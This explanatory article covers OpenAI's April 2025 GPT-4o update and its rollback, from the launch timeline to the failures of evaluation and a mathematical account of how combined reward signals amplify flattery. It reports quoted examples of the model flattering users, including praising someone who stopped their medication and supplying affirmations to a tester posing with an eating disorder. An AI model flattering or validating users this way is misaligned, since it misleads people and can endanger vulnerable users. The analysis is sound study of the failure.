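# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the problem of bundled model updates

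## What happened to ChatGPT in late April 2025?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots in which the updated model praised nearly everything they told it, including reckless decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on Monday 28 April, and by late Tuesday ChatGPT was running on an earlier version of GPT-4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short statement OpenAI published that Tuesday, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. That number covers the whole service over seven days, so it is an upper limit on how many people used the updated model, which was fully deployed for roughly three days before the withdrawal began.

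The cause was also hard to diagnose because the release was a bundled update, which combined several separately developed changes in one model. The new behavior could have come from any one of them or from some combination. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had looked good individually may have caused the sycophancy together.

### Sycophancy and its forms

In research on language models, sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. In ordinary English the word means insincere flattery for gain, which presupposes a person with motives, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. The technical sense describes a pattern in what a model writes, whatever produced it. The term is still used loosely. Batzner and colleagues counted five main ways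 researchers measure sycophancy, and criticized the research for not checking how people perceive the replies.

Some sycophancy concerns facts, as when a user states something false or doubts a correct answer and the model comes to agree. Much of it concerns matters where nobody can look up the right answer, such as whether a poem is good or whether a quarrel was the other person's fault. The literature review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes separate tests for these. One benchmark measures how quickly a model changes position when the user keeps pushing. Another, ELEPHANT, measures excessive validation of users' desired self-image. The review also covers work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems advising on personal conflicts endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

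OpenAI's own description of the April model mostly concerns personal forms of sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer follow-up published on 2 May, lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raises safety concerns, including around mental health and emotional over-reliance on the chatbot.

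OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, quotes the passage, in which OpenAI asks for "a firm sounding board" when users want criticism of their work and warns against "a sponge that doles out praise". Sycophancy was also not new in April. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN (2025) that all current models show some of it. OpenAI described the update's effect as a matter of degree, saying it made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic".

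### What the updated model wrote

The most quoted reply came from a Reddit post by a user who had asked ChatGPT for its opinion on a business selling literal "shit on a stick". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea "not just smart — it's genius" and praised the user's "incredible instinct" in planning production, safety and marketing. According to the post's title, ChatGPT also advised putting $30,000 into the venture.

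A second, more worrying reply went to a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey. CNN reported that ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." In the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken attributes what is apparently the same exchange to a Reddit user and adds that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. The evidence is therefore the user's own account.

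In a third exchange, posted on X, a user described a made-up version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The user had saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats. According to CNN, the model replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment" and that the choice was not "wrong", only "revealing".

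Screenshots like these show what the model could produce, but they are poor evidence of how often it did so, because people shared the most striking results and several had written their prompts to provoke one. One tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that would celebrate hunger. The model supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. The pretense does not make the reply harmless, since someone with a real eating disorder could have typed the same words.

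Replies also varied between users. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) describes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, most interesting and most impressive people alive, and was told yes without reservation. The journalist asked ChatGPT the same question and got a milder compliment, possibly because OpenAI had already begun fixing the problem.

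### How a chatbot gets its manner

A language model starts as a pre-trained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI described its post-training as having two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad collection of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

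A reward signal is a score. OpenAI uses several at once, including scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each score has a weight in the total, and when scores conflict, the weights determine which answer gets the higher total. If a user shows the model a weak short story, an answer that names the faults may score well for helpfulness and badly for being liked, while warm praise may do the opposite. If enough weight shifts toward being liked, the training will favour praise.

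Developers can also change a model's behavior through the system prompt, a set of instructions they place before every conversation. They can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, but doing so doesn't change the dispositions the model learned in training.

OpenAI tests a newly trained version, called a candidate model, in several ways before releasing it to everyone. Offline evaluations test the model on fixed prompts, before any real user is involved. In an A/B test, a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of users who still have the old one. Both kinds of test looked favourable for the April candidate, and OpenAI launched it although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. If a release goes wrong, the developer can do a rollback, which puts the previous version back in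 service.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI says the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, which is why reports differ on the date. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. It does not mention a new reward signal. OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and that it had put too little information in the notes.

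For the next two days the company monitored early usage and feedback. OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model's behaviour was not meeting expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced the change on X as a "first fix". His post, which VentureBeat (2025) reproduced, also said that OpenAI had launched the update with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects", a detail missing from the company's formal accounts. In its 2 May post, OpenAI described the prompt change only as a fast way to reduce the harm.

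Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued publicly during the episode that a new prompt could not undo sycophancy learned through fine-tuning, because the behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). By late Tuesday every user was back on an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*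 (2025).

It is less certain which older version OpenAI restored. OpenAI called it "the previous GPT‑4o version" and gave no name or date. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the November 2024 version, but OpenAI's release notes list a later GPT-4o update on 27 March 2025, so "previous" more naturally means the March model. The difference matters for any before-and-after comparison of the model and for what Altman said that weekend.

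### One update or several?

On Friday 25 April, almost as soon as the rollout ended, Altman announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. He also admitted that the model "glazes too much" (internet slang for praising lavishly), a phrase The Decoder quoted the next day. The Star reported that someone on X complained the same day that GPT-4o had been feeling "very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised a fix.

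Altman's best-known statement followed on Sunday, when he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made ChatGPT's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He added in the same post, which Nolan quotes in full, that parts of the new personality were very good. Altman blamed at least two updates, but both of OpenAI's formal explanations concern the one it released on 24 and 25 April.

Some independent evidence supports his version. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reprints a user's complaint from 18 April, six days before the rollout began, that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, drawing on Ars Technica's reporting, connects complaints about a relentlessly cheerful ChatGPT with the 27 March update. OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May that its staff had been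 discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

However, a few complaints are weak evidence about a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Altman may have written "the last couple" of updates loosely in a quick post. If he meant it literally, though, and if the rollback restored the March model, then OpenAI withdrew only the later of the two updates he had blamed. Sycophancy would then have been high even before its sharp rise in late April, and some of the cause would have remained after the rollback.

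### Two explanations in four days

In a statement on 29 April, OpenAI said it had adjusted ChatGPT's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". As its main remedy, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, gave much the same explanation in a question-and-answer session on Reddit within hours of the rollback, according to a second VentureBeat (2025) article.

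Willison, who had called the first statement "relatively thin", welcomed the second as something close to the report that engineers write after a service failure. In it, OpenAI said the update had combined several candidate improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

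OpenAI cited user feedback in both accounts, so the first could be an incomplete version of the second. On 29 April, it said flatly that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and gave no other explanation. On 2 May, it gave the feedback signal as an example, one of several changes, and used more cautious language ("may have", "we believe").

The two posts also seem inconsistent about whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new. In the first, OpenAI described learning from this feedback as part of how it ordinarily shapes its models, but in the second it said the update "introduced" the signal. Willison (2025), who read the second post the day it appeared, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the feedback for a couple of years but seemed never to have used it this way before.

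## How was the update assembled, and why did testing let it through?

OpenAI calls its regular revisions of the ChatGPT model "mainline updates". In its post of 2 May, OpenAI counted five major ones since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. According to the post, developers often prepare many minor adjustments to the training process and test each one independently. They then combine the adjustments, put the model through a new round of post-training, and evaluate the resulting model for launch.

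A test of one adjustment compares the current training recipe with the same recipe plus that adjustment. If the adjustment is a new reward signal, the test shows what the signal does when everything else stays the same, but not what it does in a recipe that also has newer data and a different way of handling memory. Only the final model contains all the changes, and by then the developers are deciding whether it is good enough to release. OpenAI described no intermediate step, such as retraining the final model with one adjustment left out. Its developers may have run such experiments without mentioning them, but the cautious wording about the cause ("may have played a part") suggests that they had no clear result from one on 2 May.

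The April update also came quickly, four weeks after the previous GPT-4o update on 27 March. On launch day McLaughlin, the OpenAI model designer, called it the fastest update the company had ever shipped for the main 4o line, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI did not say in its post whether the pace had shortened any of the checks.

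### Many versions, one winner

OpenAI's post describes the routine in general and mentions a single combined model. A New York Times investigation published in November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), explains more fully how the company arrived at that model. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, it reports that engineers created many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and "fuzzier traits, like intuition". The company then gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of one version, which came to be known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

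If this is right, OpenAI chose the model from several candidates, using different measures at each stage. It first filtered them by scores for intelligence and safety, which would remove a version that reasoned badly or gave out dangerous instructions. A version that flattered users could pass this stage as easily as a blunt one. A/B tests then ranked the remaining versions by how much users liked them and how often users returned. If those versions differed in how much they flattered, and users on average preferred the flattery, the tests would tend to favor a flattering version even if no one at OpenAI wanted one. Whether that happened is unknown, because OpenAI has published nothing about how sycophantic the rejected versions were.

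The sourcing for these details is uneven. Some interviewees spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, spoke on the record about the company's use of audience metrics and the scramble to fix the problem. Four unnamed employees reported HH's success in the A/B test, but the article does not say how large its lead was. It gives no specific source for the many recipes, the cut to a handful or the name HH, so a reader can trace those details only to the interviews as a whole.

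Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the same article that OpenAI went back to the late-March version, called GG inside the company. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted in 2026 also says that OpenAI returned to a March version. Both articles describe that version as sycophantic too, so Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates looks literally accurate.

According to the Times, OpenAI rolled back no further than GG because the March update had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it did not want to lose. GG also bundled several changes. In a single tweet, reproduced in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI described it as better at following detailed instructions and at technical and coding problems, with improved intuition and creativity and fewer emojis. A rollback replaces the whole model, so OpenAI could not keep the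 March coding gains and remove any flattery that had come with them.

### What was in the bundle

OpenAI published very little about the update's contents at release. There was no change log on launch day, and Neowin reported that OpenAI was not sharing new benchmark scores because improvements in "vibes", formatting and intuition for what users need are hard to quantify. The release notes later listed effects that users should notice. OpenAI described the training changes only after the rollback, when it named user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others".

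OpenAI explained only the feedback item, which included the new reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. "Memory" could mean training the model to pick better moments to save a fact about the user, which would fit the better-timed saving in the release notes. It could also mean training the model to use saved facts in its replies, which would more directly affect how personal and flattering those replies sound. "Fresher data" might mean more recent facts about the world or more recent examples of conversation. None of the named changes obviously accounts for the promised gains in science and mathematics, so one of the unnamed changes probably does.

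OpenAI did not disclose the full list of changes in the update or how much weight each reward signal carried before and after it. The missing weights matter most, because outsiders need them to check OpenAI's central claim that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI also published no ablation results, which would show how the model behaved when trained without one of the changes. Its statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually" implies that test results exist for every change, but it did not publish those either.

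Reporting in the Wall Street Journal suggests that OpenAI was using user approval to shape GPT-4o well before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that an internal shift away from professional evaluations of the chatbot's responses and towards signals from users, including one-click feedback, helped make the model so sycophantic. Passages that the blogger ziyunli copied from the report describe a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their preferences. The Journal attributes this to unnamed people involved in the training. It adds that engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model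 unsafe.

This partly explains why OpenAI's two statements seemed to disagree about whether learning from users was new. Users' choices between pairs of answers could have shaped earlier versions, while OpenAI added the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only in April. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, also read the second statement as saying OpenAI had never added such a reward before, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. But the explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI's 29 April statement mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of its usual practice.

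The Times is more definite than OpenAI about which change was to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that on the Monday of the rollback, various teams examined what had gone into HH and "discovered the culprit", which was that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. The article does not explain how the teams reached this finding or who described it to the reporters. A day of review can identify a likely cause, but showing that the model would have behaved well without it generally means training another model. Four days after the teams' review, OpenAI was still calling its view an "early assessment" and attributing the problem to several changes.

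### What each check could detect

OpenAI put candidate models through offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. The April update passed all of these except the hands-on testing, where the results were mixed.

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users. Tests like these are good at detecting when a model gets worse at something developers already measure, such as algebra. To test for sycophancy, someone has to write prompts that tempt the model to flatter, such as a poor business plan from an enthusiastic founder, and then score the replies for candour. A grader who looks only for a warm and engaging personality could give the flattering reply the better mark. OpenAI wrote that its tests of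 behaviour in particular "generally looked good", but it later concluded that its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not have one in place. OpenAI was working on such evaluations, but none were part of its launch process. It had extensive tests for some other parts of its Model Spec, including privacy, disallowed content and which instructions take priority when they conflict, but no equivalent test for the instruction against flattery.

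Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI wrote that they focused mainly on direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a crime. A sycophantic reply can hurt a user who has no bad intentions, so a test that looks for dangerous requests will tend to miss it. The closest safety tests covered high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. The user who wrote about having stopped medication was announcing a decision and looking for support, not asking a medical question. That might be why the tests did not catch the problem, though OpenAI has not explained it. The company also tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, including hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but had used those results more to track progress over time than to stop a release.

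OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not part of the launch process either. In March 2025, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. People with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to three unnamed employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months.

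That finding makes the A/B test harder to interpret, because the test counted frequent use in a model's favour. OpenAI listed its measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. By April 2025, according to the Times, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended it to the Times, saying that people come back when ChatGPT is useful to them. That is often true, and the MIT study cannot show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But a return rate doesn't show whether people came back for good advice or for praise.

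The ratings had a further weakness because the April update had added a training reward for replies that resembled those users had liked. If flattery earns thumbs-up clicks, that reward makes the model flatter more, and the flattery will then count as an improvement in an A/B test based on those clicks. A good result in the test was therefore weak evidence that the training had gone well. Side-by-side preferences may have had the same problem if, as the Journal's sources said, OpenAI also used such comparisons to train updates to GPT-4o. The test still had some value, since a model that had become slow, confusing or wrong would probably have lost users' approval, and OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something did go wrong.

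Adding up ratings also hides the cases that matter most. Suppose a new version gets 30 more thumbs-up clicks per thousand rated replies than the old one. Perhaps 27 are for warmer answers to harmless messages, and three are for congratulating people who have stopped taking their medication. The company would count all 30 as successes, including the three worst replies.

An A/B test also measures only the difference between two models. The users who kept the old version were presumably talking to GG, the model then in service. If GG was already sycophantic, the test compared HH with a flattering model rather than a neutral one. Each update in a series could pass such a test while flattering users a little more than the one before.

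The public reaction seems to contradict the test, since trial users liked HH and people online mocked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the model after its release. People who post complaints are a small and unusual group, and they may react differently from the average user who rates a response or comes back the next day. Many ordinary users may have liked HH after launch as well. In that case the A/B test measured users' preferences accurately, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as a measure of quality. Alternatively, users may enjoy praise at first and tire of it with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published the data that would distinguish these explanations.

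The expert testers, by contrast, did notice something. Before a launch, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend a significant amount of time talking to the new model and judge whether its replies feel helpful, respectful and in keeping with the company's stated values. OpenAI informally calls this work "vibe checks". It can catch a fault that nobody thought to measure, because the testers do not need a prepared question or a scoring rule. However, the result is an opinion rather than a number, so it is hard to compare with the A/B results, and a different group of testers might reach a different one.

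### The decision to launch

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said during hands-on testing that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with positive evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

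The Times describes a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which did the vibe check. One member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. According to the article, HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. In the final decision, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, "performance metrics won out over vibes".

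The Times credits Model Behavior with having turned ChatGPT, over several years, from "a prudent robot" into "a warm, empathetic friend", so the team was also unlikely to object to warmth as such. If it thought the validation excessive, its judgement deserved more weight than that of people who generally dislike friendly chatbots.

In both accounts, staff had doubts before the launch, but favourable results from users outweighed them. The accounts differ on whether anyone had identified the problem as sycophancy. This may be partly a difference in wording, since OpenAI's denial covers explicit flags raised in hands-on testing, and a discussion in a Slack channel might not count as one. Staff who complained about "tone and style" may also have meant the gushing praise later called sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Slack channel before the launch in their narrative, but they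 do not say when the team created it. Even so, OpenAI's post gives the impression that testers had only a vague sense of unease, while the Times article gives the impression that the responsible team had found the fault.

OpenAI is better placed to know what happened because it has the testers' notes, the messages and the records of the launch decision. But it wrote its post under heavy criticism, within days of the rollback, and had an interest in describing the warning as vague. The Times had sources who took part in the events, including a member of the team that ran the check, and three people gave the same account of the Slack channel. Those sources are anonymous, though, and they spoke months later, after "sycophancy" had become the standard name for the episode, so they may have remembered an early worry in the terms people adopted afterwards. The channel's creation date and first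 messages would settle much of the disagreement, and OpenAI could easily check them.

Some retellings make the warning stronger than the Times did. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the investigation as saying that the team "warned against the release". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team thought HH seemed off and discussed why, but not that it asked the company to stop the launch.

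If OpenAI's version is correct, the people who approved the update had to weigh a hunch against good numbers. If the Times version is correct, the responsible team had diagnosed a fault that the company's own Model Spec warns against, and the people who approved the update knew this or could easily have found out. That would make the launch much harder to excuse.

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. In hindsight he was clearly right about this release, but it is harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. That depends on how often expert testers have felt uneasy about models that later caused no trouble. If they have doubts about nearly every candidate, their mild doubt about this one was weak evidence, but if they rarely object, it should have delayed the launch. OpenAI has since promised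 to let qualitative concerns block a release, but it has not published a record of past vibe checks and how those releases turned out.

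## How can changes that each look beneficial produce a sycophantic model together?

OpenAI believes that the April changes, each of which had passed its own test, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", the main score in its training mix. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning allows this even if none of the separate tests was mistaken.

### From many scores to one

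Reinforcement learning needs a single score for every reply, and the simplest way to combine several reward signals into one is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r₁ is a reply's score on the first signal, w₁ is the weight the developer gives that signal, and R is the total reward. OpenAI has not said that it combined the signals for GPT-4o this way, but its researchers have done so elsewhere. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), the total reward for training a chatbot is the default score plus a weighted sum of further terms, such as whether a refusal sounds judgmental.

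Adding rewards together loses information, because the training algorithm receives only R, the total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that with equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer to a mathematics problem gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format.

The primary signal can lose influence in such a sum even if nobody intends it. New signals that favor the opposite behavior can outweigh it while its own weight stays the same. If the developer keeps the total weight fixed, as Yuan and colleagues do in their formula, adding a signal can also reduce the primary signal's weight. For example, if the primary signal holds 60% of the weight and a new signal takes 20%, with the others shrinking in proportion, the primary signal falls to 48%.

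Some algorithms also rescale the rewards. They score several replies to the same prompt, then divide each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. A new signal that varies a lot between replies widens the spread, so a given difference on the primary signal counts for less even though that signal's weight hasn't changed. OpenAI's phrase fits any of these possibilities, and the company has not said which it meant.

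### What training does with the total

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and researchers call this set of probabilities a policy. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning, training maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The smaller b is, the further the model can move from its starting policy.

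This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the result, so the gain in reward minus the extra penalty must be the same for every reply. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the short calculation that follows from this condition. The result is

log(new probability) = log(starting probability) + R/b + constant

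where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Equivalently, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/b). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the same formula another way and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it after control theorists had already found it.

Because R is a sum, each signal adds its own term to the logarithm of a reply's probability. The formula also covers changes outside the reward. For example, new data in supervised fine-tuning changes the reply's starting probability, which shifts the same logarithm before reinforcement learning begins.

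The formula also shows how quickly a trait grows. Let g be a score for the trait, such as 1 if a reply flatters the user and 0 if it does not, and let t = 1/b be the strength of optimisation. If p₀ is a reply's starting probability, the average level of the trait after training is

average of g = Σ p₀ g e^(tR) / Σ p₀ e^(tR)

with both sums running over all possible replies. Differentiating this fraction with respect to t gives the average of g × R, minus the average of g times the average of R. That difference is the definition of covariance, so

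rate of change of the average of g = Cov(g, R)

The covariance is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to earn higher rewards, and negative when they tend to earn lower ones. It can change during training because it depends on the replies the model gives at that point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as a step towards their analysis of flattery.

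The covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances:

Cov(g, R) = w₁Cov(g, r₁) + w₂Cov(g, r₂) + w₃Cov(g, r₃) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal contributes −0.10 to the covariance with flattery and each of three new signals contributes +0.04. Adding any one of the new signals brings the total to −0.06, and adding two brings it to −0.02, so stronger training still reduces flattery. Adding all three brings it to +0.02, so stronger training increases flattery.

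Each signal can improve the trait its developers were targeting. A signal that makes replies more helpful but also slightly more flattering will pass a test of helpfulness, and the flattery will go unnoticed if nobody measures it.

This explanation works only if several separately developed changes all increased flattery, which would be an odd coincidence if their side effects were random. It is less odd if OpenAI kept changes that users liked, since user approval could favour flattery in tests of individual changes, as it could in the A/B tests of whole versions. OpenAI has not said how much its tests of the individual changes relied on user approval. In a different setting, Moskovitz et al. found in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the correlation between the parts of a combined reward strongly affects when further optimisation starts to do harm.

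### An invented example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model chooses between two replies, one flattering and one candid. It starts out equally likely to give either, so the log-odds of flattery (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 0. The primary signal lowers the log-odds by 4, which reduces the chance of flattery to about 1 in 56. Three further changes each raise the log-odds by 1.5.

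| Changes added | Log-odds of flattery | Share of flattering replies | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 1.8% | |
| One | −2.5 | 7.6% | about 6 points |
| Two | −1.0 | 26.9% | about 19 points |
| Three | +0.5 | 62.2% | about 35 points |

The three changes are identical, but the third raises the share of flattering replies about six times as much as the first. Each adds 1.5 to the log-odds of flattery, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. This leaves flattery fairly rare if it was rare before, but if it already appears in a quarter of replies, the same change makes it appear in most of them. Someone watching the rate would therefore see a sudden jump.

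Testing the changes separately would therefore give a misleading forecast. Each one alone adds about 6 points, so a developer who added the three results would expect a rate of about 19%, less than a third of the true rate. Statisticians call this gap an interaction. It appears here only when the developer measures effects in percentage points, because the three effects add up exactly on the log-odds scale.

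A test that counted flattering replies would still have given a warning, because the first change alone makes them four times as common. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process. A more general test would have shown that about 94 replies in 100 were as candid as before, and users might have preferred the other six.

The starting point also matters. If the model already in service was at −2.5 instead of −4, two changes would be enough to reach 62.2%. According to the New York Times investigation, the March version that ChatGPT users already had was itself sycophantic.

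The example shows that OpenAI's explanation is possible, but not that it is correct. One change that added 4.5 and two that added nothing would produce the same 62.2%.

### A formal condition for sycophancy

So far the argument applies to any trait. Shapira and Procaccia, at Harvard, and Benadè, at Boston University, applied it to sycophancy in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. Its score serves as the reward signal. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied, so their analysis fits factual sycophancy better than the extravagant praise of April 2025.

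Shapira and colleagues test whether training will amplify agreement with a false belief in a prompt by dividing the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For each group, they take the average of e^(R/b) under the starting policy, where R is a reply's reward and a larger b means weaker optimisation. Training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing group has the higher average. If optimisation is weak, the test reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards.

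Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring replies. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99 of every 100 correcting replies score 0 and the other scores 10. The average rewards are 1 and 0.1, so light training makes the model agree more. Under heavy training, the rare correction that scores 10 dominates and agreement falls. A rare flattering reply with a very high score would have the opposite effect. Testing a new signal at low strength may therefore wrongly predict whether a full training run will increase or reduce agreement.

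The size of the shift also depends on how mixed the model's replies are at the start. If the model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, training has almost no agreeing replies to reinforce. This may help explain why OpenAI's offline evaluations in mathematics and coding did not reveal the problem. Training is unlikely to make a model change a calculation it is sure of to please a user, but the model could describe a user's poem or business plan in many ways, some of them flattering.

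Shapira and colleagues trace a reward model's bias toward agreement to the people who compared the replies. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one matter. If the log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply are positive on average, a reward model that can represent their preferences accurately will give agreeing replies a higher average score. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few agreeing replies that almost everybody rejects can pull the average below zero.

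Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, since people may reward answers that share their own mistakes. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own prompts.

Researchers tested how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

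A second experiment checked whether this preference predicted behaviour. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where it scored correction higher. Separately, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

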